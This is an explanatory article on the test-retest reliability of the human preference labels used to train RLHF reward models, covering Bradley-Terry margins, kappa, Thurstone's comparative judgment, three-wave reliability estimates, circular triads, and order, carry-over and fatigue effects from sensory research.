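# Test-retest reliability of the human comparisons used to train reward models

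## Comparison labels, reward models and the kinds of rater consistency

A reward model gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses. Developers train it on comparison labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and computer science.

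Raters are the people who supply the labels. Test-retest reliability, a concept long used in psychology and medicine, is how consistently the same rater judges the same item on separate occasions. For comparison labels, we can ask whether a rater who preferred response A still prefers it two weeks later and, if not, what the reward model has learned.

### From the rater's screen to a score

In an invented example of a comparison label, a rater sees a user's prompt with two responses and has to choose the more helpful one. The prompt is "I lost my job today. What should I do?" Response A tells the user to apply for unemployment benefits, check the severance terms and draw up a budget. Response B offers sympathy and suggests calling a friend before deciding anything.

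Raters usually give their preference on a graded scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal memories, participants saw two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Some early projects used eight steps, an even number that rules out ties. But as Lambert explains in a chapter on preference data, developers then reduced the answer to a binary one for training, so slight and strong preferences got the same label. Lambert also warns that "chosen" means only that the rater preferred a response to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

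The reward model is typically a language model with an altered last layer, which outputs a single number in place of the next word. Call the two numbers r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, connects them to the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5. The difference, called the reward margin, is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. A margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

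Training works on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each label then pushes the margin in the direction that lowers the loss, with a force equal to the probability that the model had assigned to the other answer. A label for A therefore pushes with force 0.27, and a label for B pushes back with force 0.73. Over many labels the pushes balance when 73% of them favour A. So the margin the model settles on is, roughly, a re-expression of how often raters made each choice. (Roughly, because real datasets seldom hold more than a few labels on any one pair, and the model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs.)

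Developers can have a chatbot write several responses and use the reward model's scores to keep the highest-scoring one, a method Lambert calls best-of-N. They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both methods use the reward model in place of a rater to score responses that no rater has judged.

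### Where human comparisons remain in 2026

Much of today's training doesn't need human raters. A computer can assign the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running a program against tests. Another language model can also make the comparisons, which is called AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about $1 to $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than one cent.

Human comparisons are still used despite this. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards across 21 environments, followed by a software engineering stage and a separate RLHF stage. NVIDIA trained the reward model for the RLHF stage on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, votes from the public comparison site Arena, and human preferences it had collected more recently. It also used this reward model during the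 21-environment stage.

That reward model is generative: it writes out an assessment of the responses, whereas a Bradley-Terry model only outputs a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller sibling, cites research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. Training a generative reward model can still depend on human raters, though. NVIDIA rewarded the smaller model's judge for matching a "ground-truth" ranking, which in the HelpSteer3 and Arena data comes from a person's choice.

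Other developers publish less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but gives no quantities. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The textbook summarizes the trade-off by describing human data as "high-noise and low-bias". Repeated judgments can provide direct evidence of the noise but much less evidence of the bias.

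### What "consistent" can mean

The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify whether its probability describes variation within raters or between them. A figure of 73% could mean that every rater picks A 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. The loss treats the two cases identically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no effects of the individual rater, among the model's assumptions and adds that real data often violate them.

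Distinguishing the cases requires two measurements. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated items on which the same rater gives the same answer both times. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two different raters give the same answer. An invented table shows how much the two measurements can differ. It uses four pairs of responses, each with one practical and one consoling response, in varying order.

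| Pair | Practical response | Rater 1, Monday | Rater 1, two weeks later | Rater 2, Monday | Rater 2, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | B |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | B |

Both raters have a test-retest agreement of 100%, but their inter-rater agreement is 0%, because Rater 1 always prefers practical advice and Rater 2 always prefers comfort. Reward-model training normally pools the labels, which here gives each pair two votes for A and two for B. The best-fitting margin is therefore zero on all four pairs. Two raters who tossed coins would also have produced margins of zero on average. A developer who looked only at inter-rater agreement might blame careless work, even though the labels record two clear and opposite preferences.

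Raters can also be inconsistent within a session. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If the rater prefers C to A, the preferences are circular, and no three scores can reproduce them, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). With one label for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's text, notes that preferences can become circular when the choice is complex.

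A rater can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without being unstable. If accuracy, tone and length each decide a different comparison, the rater can repeat the same circle every time and score 100% on a retest. The absence of circles is also weak evidence of reliability. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which only two are circular, so a rater who chose at random would avoid a circle in three-quarters of triples on average.

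A label is valid if it measures what the developer wanted it to measure. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters recovers the true signal. Their example of how the task can fail is the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

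Suppose the team that wrote the instructions for the job-loss prompt used "helpful" to mean actionable, but Rater 2 reads it as emotionally supportive. Rater 2 picks the sympathetic response on Monday, two weeks later and every time after that, so the ratings are perfectly reliable but always wrong for the question the team meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that consistency checks cannot detect this error, because the answers reflect a real preference about a different quality. Hiring more raters with the same reading would make the data look even better, since inter-rater agreement would rise along with the error.

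Screening can even make the data worse. Keeping only the raters with the best retest scores would retain Rater 2 and exclude a rater who understood the instructions but picked the intended response only 70% of the time. Finding the misreading requires interviewing raters about how they understand the criterion, or testing statistically whether groups of raters treat the same item differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both.

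### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw percentages of agreement have a weakness: two sets of careless answers will match fairly often by luck. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would give and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a rater compares a new chatbot with an old one on 100 pairs, twice. The rater prefers the new chatbot both times for 68 pairs, prefers the old one both times for 8, and switches on the other 24, 12 in each direction. Observed agreement is 76%. But the rater chose the new chatbot for 80 of the 100 pairs in each round, and two unrelated sets of answers that each favored it 80% of the time would be expected to match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2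 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

If the rater had chosen each chatbot half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% would have given a kappa of 0.52. So a percentage from one study can't be compared directly with a kappa from another, and neither can two kappas if one set of items was far more lopsided than the other. For comparison labels, if the researcher codes each answer as "left" or "right", shuffles the sides and allows no ties, chance agreement is near 50%, and kappa is about twice the proportion of agreement, minus one.

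Kappa in this form suits answers that fall into categories. When raters score each response on a scale, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If true quality varies across responses with a variance of 4, and a rater's repeated ratings of one response vary with a variance of 1, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the same rater judges responses that are closer in quality, with a true variance of 1, the ICC drops to 0.5 even though the rater is just as consistent. Low reliability can therefore come from the choice of items as well as from the rater, and a modern chatbot's responses to one prompt are often close in quality.

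### The reliability-stability matrix

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-by-two matrix that combines two kinds of agreement to suggest why labels vary. It calls agreement between raters reliability and agreement within raters stability.

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| **High stability within raters** | Varied perspectives; a subjective item | A straightforward item; good-quality labels |
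| **Low stability within raters** | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or values that changed between sessions |

Raters 1 and 2 belong in the top left cell. The authors expected the bottom right cell to stay nearly empty, and arithmetic supports this. If two raters each pick A 70% of the time, and every choice is independent, each rater repeats their own answer 58% of the time and matches the other's answer 58% of the time. Independent raters whose tendencies don't shift cannot, on average, match each other more often than they match themselves.

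Abercrombie and colleagues then tested the matrix. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive text. They labelled them again two weeks later and changed about a quarter of their answers. These were category labels on single items, not comparisons. Two researchers separately marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, those marks should have corresponded to the two kinds of agreement.

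The differences between the three groups were very small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and the authors write that the experiments "failed to validate" their theory that the matrix can separate subjectivity from ambiguity. The bottom right cell contained 9% of the items, though with so few raters some items will fall there by chance.

The failure may be partly due to the standard used to test the matrix. The two researchers who supplied it agreed little with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and such an unreliable standard could hide a real pattern. The matrix is therefore a plausible set of guesses, with no evidence yet for its central distinction. The bottom left cell needs particular care with comparison labels, because a pair lands there whenever its two responses are about equally good. A rater who picks A from such a pair one week and B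 the next may have fully understood the task and read both responses carefully.

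## Measurement theory for repeated comparisons

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that people judge the same pair of things differently on successive occasions, and he built a theory of measurement on those changes. His examples were shades of grey, lifted weights, handwriting and children's drawings, but the theory's mathematics applies to any two options when one can have more of some quality than the other.

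### Why close pairs get inconsistent answers

In Thurstone's account, everything a person looks at evokes a value that fluctuates around a typical level. The person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. Thurstone called the size of the fluctuation the discriminal dispersion and expected it to be large for ambiguous items. Economists and psychologists now call such models random-utility models.

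Suppose that, for one rater, the value of the practical response to the job-loss prompt averages 6 and the value of the sympathetic response averages 5, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference then averages 1, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. It is above zero 76% of the time, so the rater picks the practical response about that often. The figure would be 98% if the averages were 6 and 3, and 53% if they were 5.1 and 5. Thurstone later wrote in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* that a slight difference in quality produces only a slight majority.

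The general law works backwards from the observed choices to the distance between the typical values:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. The term x₁₂ converts the proportion of choices into standard deviations (76% becomes 0.71), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations on one occasion. A generous mood makes both responses look better, which makes r positive, and much of the mood's effect cancels out of the difference. Contrast pushes r in the negative direction, because a very good response can make the other look worse. For rough work, Thurstone set r to zero and the two dispersions equal, which gives a distance of 1.41 × x₁₂, measured in units of the dispersion. In the example, 1.41 × 0.71 gives the distance of 1.

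The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone used a normal one. The curves have almost the same shape, so a reward margin is the same kind of distance as a separation on Thurstone's scale. Both models need some inconsistency in the choices to estimate that distance. If a rater always picks the same response from a pair, the labels show which one the rater prefers but not by how much, and training on those labels alone would push the margin up without limit. A 76 to 24 split determines a finite margin. The 24% are not necessarily mistakes. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone writes that there is no objective standard of correctness for single comparisons of this sort, and that the percentages are "merely proportions of similar judgments".

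The unit of distance, however, is the dispersion of the rater's own judgments. If tiredness triples that dispersion, responses three of the original units apart will get the same 76–24 split that an alert rater gives to responses one unit apart. A rater's inconsistency therefore shows how close two responses are only relative to how noisy the rater is.

Thurstone's law originally described one observer who judges each pair many times, but developers usually collect one label each from many people. Thurstone allowed this substitution as a practical assumption, provided the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. A group is split this way when some raters always want practical advice and others always want comfort.

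### From choice probability to test-retest agreement

Let p be the choice probability, the chance that a given rater picks response A from a given pair on any one occasion. If the two occasions are independent, the rater picks A both times with probability p × p and B both times with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Adding these gives the expected test-retest agreement:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Choice probability of the favoured response | Test-retest agreement | Chance that the majority of five votes picks it |
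|---|---|---|
| 50% (no favourite) | 50% | – |
| 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement is lower than the probability of choosing the favoured response, except when that probability is 50% or 100%, because the rater can give the less usual answer on either occasion. A rater who picks the favoured response 60% of the time repeats barely more answers than someone tossing a coin. Agreement well below 50% can't come from random variation. It would suggest that the rater had changed their mind, or was choosing by side of the screen while the experimenter swapped the responses between sides.

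One study in which people repeated their judgments of AI responses found 68% agreement. If every pair has the same choice probability, the formula gives p = 0.8, meaning the rater chooses the favored response four times in five on every pair. The same 68% would also result if the rater were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. The certain pairs would contribute 36 percentage points of agreement, and the random choices would match half the time, contributing another 32.

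If a rater picks their favourite 80% of the time, more votes help greatly. The majority matches the favourite 90% of the time with three votes and 94% with five. If the rater has no preference, five votes still produce a majority, but a fresh set of five would produce the opposite majority half the time. Extra votes are still useful here because the split approaches 50–50, which moves the margin towards zero, the correct value for such a pair. The same applies to averaging over different raters, as long as they lean the same way.

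Telling the two cases apart takes at least four judgments per pair. With three, the rater gives the same answer every time on 52% of pairs in both cases. With four, the judgments will split two against two on 15% of pairs if every p is 0.8, and on 24% in the mixed case.

### The ceiling on predicting a single label

Developers often test a reward model by counting how many held-out comparison labels it predicts correctly. Even a model that gave the exact choice probability p for every pair would get some labels wrong. The best prediction for each pair is the more likely label, which is correct with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p.

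Test-retest agreement puts limits on the average of m. For any m from 0.5 to 1, m² + (1 − m)² is no larger than m, so the best possible accuracy is at least as high as the agreement. The upper limit comes from rewriting the agreement on a pair as (1 + (2m − 1)²) / 2. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and so

agreement ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

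If a rater gives the same answer twice on 68% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting that rater's labels is between 68% and 80%. The ceiling is 80% if the rater has a 0.8 probability of choosing their preferred response on every pair. It is 68% if the rater always gives the same answer on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest. A reward model that predicts 75% of the labels could therefore be as much as five points below the ceiling, or it could be above it, in which case the labels are not independent or the test data have leaked into training.

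Vision scientists already use these limits. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, asked observers which of two brief displays contained a faint striped pattern. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a shuffled order. Neri compared the observers' answers with those of a simple computer model of vision, and the agreement fell within the predicted range.

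Other researchers treat an observer's self-agreement as the upper bound on how often a model can match that observer. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* did so after five observers had judged 1,000 images twice. By the derivation above, self-agreement is the lower end of the range. A model without noise can match a noisy person more often than the person matches themselves on every pair where the person has a leaning but isn't certain.

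The limits also change when the labels come from a pool of people. A standard reward model gives one answer for everyone, so at best it predicts the majority's choice. Inter-rater agreement then replaces test-retest agreement in the formula. If two randomly chosen raters agree on 60% of pairs, the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one random rater's label is between 60% and 72%, however consistent each rater is.

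All of this assumes two options with no ties, independent occasions, no memory of the first answer and no real change of mind. The assumption about memory is the most worrying, because a rater who remembers the first choice and repeats it raises the agreement and makes the upper limit on accuracy look too high. Small samples also add uncertainty. With 50 repeated pairs, an observed agreement of 68% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, which corresponds to an upper limit on accuracy between 66% and 89%.

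### How much of the disagreement is between people

A group of raters will usually have different choice probabilities for the same pair. Write p̄ for their average. Test-retest agreement, averaged over the raters, is 1 − 2p̄ + 2 × (the average of p²). Two different raters, drawn at random from a large group, agree with probability 1 − 2p̄ + 2p̄². Subtracting the second from the first leaves twice the difference between the average square and the squared average, and that difference is the variance:

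test-retest agreement − inter-rater agreement = 2 × variance of p across raters

The gap thus measures stable differences between people. If half of a large group always prefers practical advice and half always prefers comfort, each rater's p is 1 or 0, and the variance of p is 0.25. Test-retest agreement is 100% and inter-rater agreement is 50%, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If all raters have the same p, even a p of 0.5, the gap is zero.

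The same algebra gives rough estimates for two of the four text-labelling tasks in the experiments by Abercrombie and colleagues, because those two offered only two labels. When judging whether a text was offensive, raters repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time and matched another rater's 68.3% of the time. The 6.1-point gap implies that the chance of calling a given text offensive has a variance of about 0.03 between raters, or a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

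Two different raters disagreed on 31.7% of items, and single raters disagreed with themselves on 25.6%. So about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between raters would have appeared even if one person had given both answers. In the other two-label task, which asked whether a phrase refers to something, the two rates differed by 4.3 points and the proportion was again about four-fifths. The researchers had picked items that earlier raters disagreed about, so neither result applies to text labelling in general.

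The identity can also mislead when people change over time. Raters who label in the same week may see the same news or get the same new instructions. If this shifts all their choice probabilities in the same direction before the retest, test-retest agreement falls but inter-rater agreement within each session may not, so the gap between the two understates how much people differ. A gap clearly below zero suggests such a shift, since a variance can't be negative.

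### Separating noise from a change of mind

If a rater gives a different answer two weeks later, the change may be measurement noise, or the rater's view may have changed. Testing on only two occasions can't distinguish these explanations. Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that two occasions give one correlation, which depends on two unknowns, the noise in the measurement and the stability of the underlying attitude.

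The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third occasion can solve the problem. Noise enters once at each measurement, however long the interval, but real changes accumulate. In Heise's model, the correlation between neighbouring occasions is reliability × stability, and the correlation between the first and third is reliability × the two stabilities multiplied together. The stabilities cancel out:

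reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If raters judge the same pairs in January, February and March, with the sides shuffled so that left and right are equally common answers, the correlation between two months' labels is twice their agreement minus one. In this example, the labels agree on 80% of pairs from January to February and from February to March, so both correlations are 0.6. If the January and March labels also agree on 80%, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.6 and stability is 1, so all the inconsistency is noise. If they agree on only 72.5%, their correlation is 0.45, reliability is 0.8, and stability is 0.75 per month, which means that some of the raters' preferences really changed.

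Valera's example shows how far a retest correlation can fall below a test's reliability. Seventy-four adults took a test on family planning before a three-day course, just after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, which would suggest a mediocre test if read as its reliability. Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.98. The correlation was low because the trainees' knowledge had changed, as the course intended.

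The method assumes that reliability is the same on all three occasions, that errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, and that the first true value can influence the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the model to 265 items from a large American survey that had questioned the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Average reliability was 0.88 for factual items and 0.66 for attitude items.

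Hout and Hastings's employment items probably violated the third assumption. They suspected that people who had a job in 2006 and lost it in the recession were more likely to be working again by 2010 than people who had been jobless all along. A rater who misread the instructions in one session and then recovered would violate the assumption in the same way. The formula can also give impossible estimates when the correlation in its denominator is small. One survey item had an estimated reliability of 10, although the maximum should be 1.

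### Circular triads

Checking for circular preferences needs only a single session, which makes it much cheaper. Kendall and Babington Smith worked out the method in 1940 for a judge who compares every pair in a set. In any three items without a circle, exactly one item beats the other two. So one can count the wins of each item, work out how many pairs of victims each winner has, and subtract the total from the number of possible triads:

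circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2

where n is the number of items and w is each item's number of wins. With four responses there are four triads. If one response wins all three of its comparisons and the others win one each, the sum is 3 and one triad is circular. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the count by the largest possible number of circles, which is 2 for four items and 14 for seven, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means no circles.

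A rater can get a perfect score and still be completely unstable. A rater who prefers longer responses on Monday and shorter ones two weeks later would produce no circular triads in either session, but their test-retest agreement would be 0%. Ordinary wavering is also hard to detect by counting circular triads. If a rater picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they pick A over C 94% of the time. On a retest, this rater would change one answer in four on average, yet only about 8% of triads would be circular.

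Circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) can't occur when raters rank responses from best to worst, and they can't be detected when each response appears in only one pair, because there are no triads to check. *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison* (Brown and Peterson, 2009), a review of research on paired choices, accordingly treats consistency within a set of choices and test-retest reliability as separate measures.

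### Is there always a preference to measure?

Random-utility models treat each choice as a noisy reading of a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the preference always exists. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but replies anyway. People construct other preferences only when asked, from whichever considerations come to mind.

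Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the distinction with ratings, not comparisons, from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and they classify this as a non-attitude. A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person. They call that a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The classification relies heavily on content. An inconsistency counts as a non-attitude if the text gives no plausible reason to care. That is reasonable for a greeting, but it doesn't independently test what the rater was thinking.

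The argument for random utility is that none of this needs a new theory. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference of known size, and a developer can defend training on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when people construct their preferences from legitimate considerations. Drawing on different considerations each time is very close to Thurstone's fluctuating values. But they object that the same model also covers answers with no preference behind them, and answers that depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

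Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008) found that people became faster and more consistent over a long random sequence of paired choices among goods and sums of money. They suggest that people begin with imprecise preferences and refine them through experience. This finding fits both the view that people construct their preferences and a random-utility model whose dispersion shrinks during the session. In both cases the choice probability changes, so an early answer and a late one are not two draws from the same p.

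A 50–50 split gives a margin of zero whether the rater is indifferent or finds the two responses equally attractive. The cause affects what the developer should do next, but repeating the same pair will never reveal it. Changing the pair so that one response is clearly better on the quality in question might reveal it, because a rater with a real but balanced preference should move towards that response, while a rater with no preference should stay near 50%.

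Answers that follow presentation order are a bigger problem for the simple model, because a rater who always picks the first response will score 100% on a retest that keeps the order, which under the model implies a very strong preference. Supporters of the standard approach reply that the field already has richer noise models, with extra parameters for individual raters and items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these tools exist but argue that the causes call for different remedies. A developer should discard or downweight a non-attitude, ask a better question where people construct their preferences, and repair a faulty task. The developer can't tell which of these to do from extra parameters in one noise distribution.

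They also argue that less consistent raters' judgments lean in one direction, which standard noise models handle badly. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. This evidence is limited because a rater who puts most prompts near 100 has little room to vary, which could produce part of the pattern by itself. The finding also concerns ratings of similar prompts, not repeated comparisons.

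The two sides disagree less about presentation order than they seem to. A richer model can estimate and remove an order effect, but only if the developer varied the order and recorded it. Non-attitudes are harder to correct for, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by their consistency would improve a reward model.

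## Laboratory evidence on order, carry-over and fatigue, and how to control them

Psychologists and food scientists have collected paired comparisons since the nineteenth century, and they found early on that choices depend on more than the two items being compared. The order of the pair, the items judged before it, the judge's fatigue and the answers available can all affect the choice. Most of the experiments used weights, tones or snacks, so their effect sizes are a poor guide to those for AI responses, but the mechanisms and controls are more general.

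### Which item comes first

Gustav Fechner, who founded the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, noticed in 1860 that the order in which people lifted weights affected how they compared them. Researchers have since found such time-order errors in hearing, vision and taste, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*.

Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed one of the largest experiments on order, a commercial test of ten chewing gums on 8,000 people in American shopping malls. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of mineral water, and six minutes later started on a second gum. Every gum came first as often as it came second, so if order had no effect, about half the people should have preferred the first gum they tried, but 60.8% did.

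People also tended to prefer the first gum's aroma, flavour and texture. But 55.5% of those with an opinion said the second gum stuck more to the teeth. Sticking is a fault, so this answer also fits a general preference for whichever gum came first. The order effect was smaller when people could see the brand names (58.2% chose the first gum, against 63.4% in the blind test). Hunt had predicted this, on the theory that people rely on position when they have little other information.

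Older whiskey tests by Mitchell, which Hunt reviews, support the theory. Mitchell used four pairs of whiskeys that ranged from very different to identical. The bias towards the first glass was not significant for the most different pair, and it grew as the whiskeys became more alike.

A constant bias towards the first item would produce this pattern by itself. Suppose coming first adds 0.5 to an item's margin. Someone with no preference between two whiskeys would then pick the first 62% of the time. Someone who prefers one of them by a margin of 3 would pick it 97% of the time when it came first and 92% when it came second, so order would make little difference. Two good chatbot responses to the same prompt are more like the similar whiskeys.

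In other experiments, people favoured the second item or neither position. Hunt cites an analysis of 463 product tests in which the first product led by at least two percentage points in 31% of tests and the second in 36%. These similar totals combine two opposite order effects. In foods, the second product led in 115 tests and the first in 60. In household products and toiletries, by subtraction, the first led in 85 tests and the second in 50. The analysts did not report how many people took part in each test, so some of these leads will be due to chance.

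The direction of the order effect can also change within one task. In another experiment that Hunt reviews, people comparing two tones tended to choose the second. A longer gap between the tones reversed the bias, and telling people how well they were doing removed it. Researchers therefore have to measure the order effect for each new task.

### Memory for the first item

When two items come one after the other, the judge compares the second with a memory of the first. Schönsberg, Giana and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network*, had 16 people each complete about 1,000 trials in which they felt two vibrations in succession and reported which was stronger. People were right 90% of the time when a vibration of strength 80 came before one of 105, but only 69% of the time when the order was reversed.

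The researchers' explanation is that the memory of the first vibration drifts towards the average of recent ones, which in this experiment was near 80. A remembered 105 therefore moves closer to the 80 that follows it, and a remembered 80 stays where it is. The internal reference model, one of two theories compared by Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, puts the drift into a formula:

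remembered value = g × reference from earlier trials + (1 − g) × first item

If g is 0.3 and the reference is 80, a first vibration of 105 is remembered as 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 105 = 97.5. If the second vibration is 80, the judge has to detect a difference of 17.5 instead of the real 25. Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, argue that this drift makes sense because blending a noisy memory with what is typical gives a better guess on average.

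This drift is harder for Thurstone's model to account for than a simple bias towards one position, which shifts every choice in the same direction. The order of the two vibrations changed how well people could tell them apart, and a model that depends only on the difference between two values does not allow for that.

The effect is common in laboratory work. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, pooled experiments in which one item stayed the same on every trial and the other varied. People could detect smaller differences when the unchanging item came first. The standardized effect was 0.61 for judgments of duration and 0.86 for other qualities such as brightness and loudness. A few earlier studies had found the reverse for very short durations. Kelber and colleagues tested for that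 reversal in four experiments with 40 observers each, using flashes and gaps as short as 20 milliseconds, and didn't find it in any condition.

Judgments of taste show a related pattern. In a 1967 study, people who heard two equally pleasant pieces of music tended to prefer the second, while people who heard two equally unpleasant ones tended to prefer the first. Hellström cites this study in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference* and explains the result by proposing that people give the first item less weight. This makes the first piece seem closer to neutral, and so less pleasant or less unpleasant than the second.

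Hellström tested the idea on 32 students who compared colour patterns and 30 people who compared short jingles. In both groups, choices depended significantly more on the second item than on the first, but neither group showed a statistically significant average preference for the second item.

If the same weighting applies to AI responses, raters would tend to favor the second of two excellent answers and the first of two poor ones. A developer who checked for an order effect across a mixed set of prompts might find none, because these opposite effects would cancel.

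The wording of a question can also favour one item. In a survey cited by Hellström, students compared tennis and soccer. 35% found tennis more exciting when the question named tennis first, and 77% did when it named soccer first. One explanation is that people start from the features of the sport that is the subject of the question and check whether the other sport has them. Hellström instead suspects the same underweighting of the first alternative. The results fit both explanations. An answer scale that runs from "A is much better than B" downwards could also favour one item.

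### Adaptation and carry-over

A carry-over effect is the influence of earlier items on the judgment of the present one. In tasting, the effect is partly physical, because flavours linger and the tongue adapts to repeated exposure. Mitchell believed the second whiskey tasted stronger, and so less pleasant, because it built on the trace left by the first. To test this, Mitchell gave half the tasters an extra whiskey before the pair. Only the group without the extra drink showed a bias towards the first glass of the pair.

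Hunt points out that if each drink makes the next one less pleasant, the second test whiskey should still have been at a disadvantage after the extra glass. Mitchell's theory works only if the effect stops growing after one drink, and the experiment did not show that it does.

Adaptation and comparison between samples can jointly affect judgments. *Effects of order of tasting in sensory difference tests using apple juice* (2009) tested tasters on sets of three samples drawn from two easily confused apple juices, with various rinsing routines between samples. Two existing theories of tasting order did not explain the results, but a new model did. It combined a gradual build-up of adaptation with contrast, the tendency to judge a sample against the others in the test.

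Carry-over isn't limited to taste. In the vibration experiment, choices also depended on the previous pairs, and this influence faded over time. The weaker the last vibration of the previous pair, the more often people called the second vibration of the present pair stronger. Likewise, a rater who has just read an excellent response may judge the next one by a higher standard. The higher standard cancels out if it applies equally to both responses in the next pair, but it biases the comparison if it affects one more than the other, as memory drift does.

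### Fatigue and practice

Most of the sensory evidence on long sessions comes from ratings of single items. In a 1970 study that Hunt reviews, people who rated between four and 12 foods gave lower scores in the second half of the session. Merkel, Hehn and colleagues pooled 80 consumer tests in *Quantifying the 1PoE* and found that people rated the first sample of a session a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the later ones.

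One possible cause of the effect is nerves, which should fade with experience. Another is that the senses are rested at the start of a session. Merkel and colleagues found no reliable decline in the effect across repeated sessions, and practically no difference between newcomers and experienced participants. Trained panels still showed the effect, though it was smaller, at about 0.11 standard deviations. These results favour the sensory explanation. But in one test of 500 people the effect shrank over three sessions, so experience may matter in some settings.

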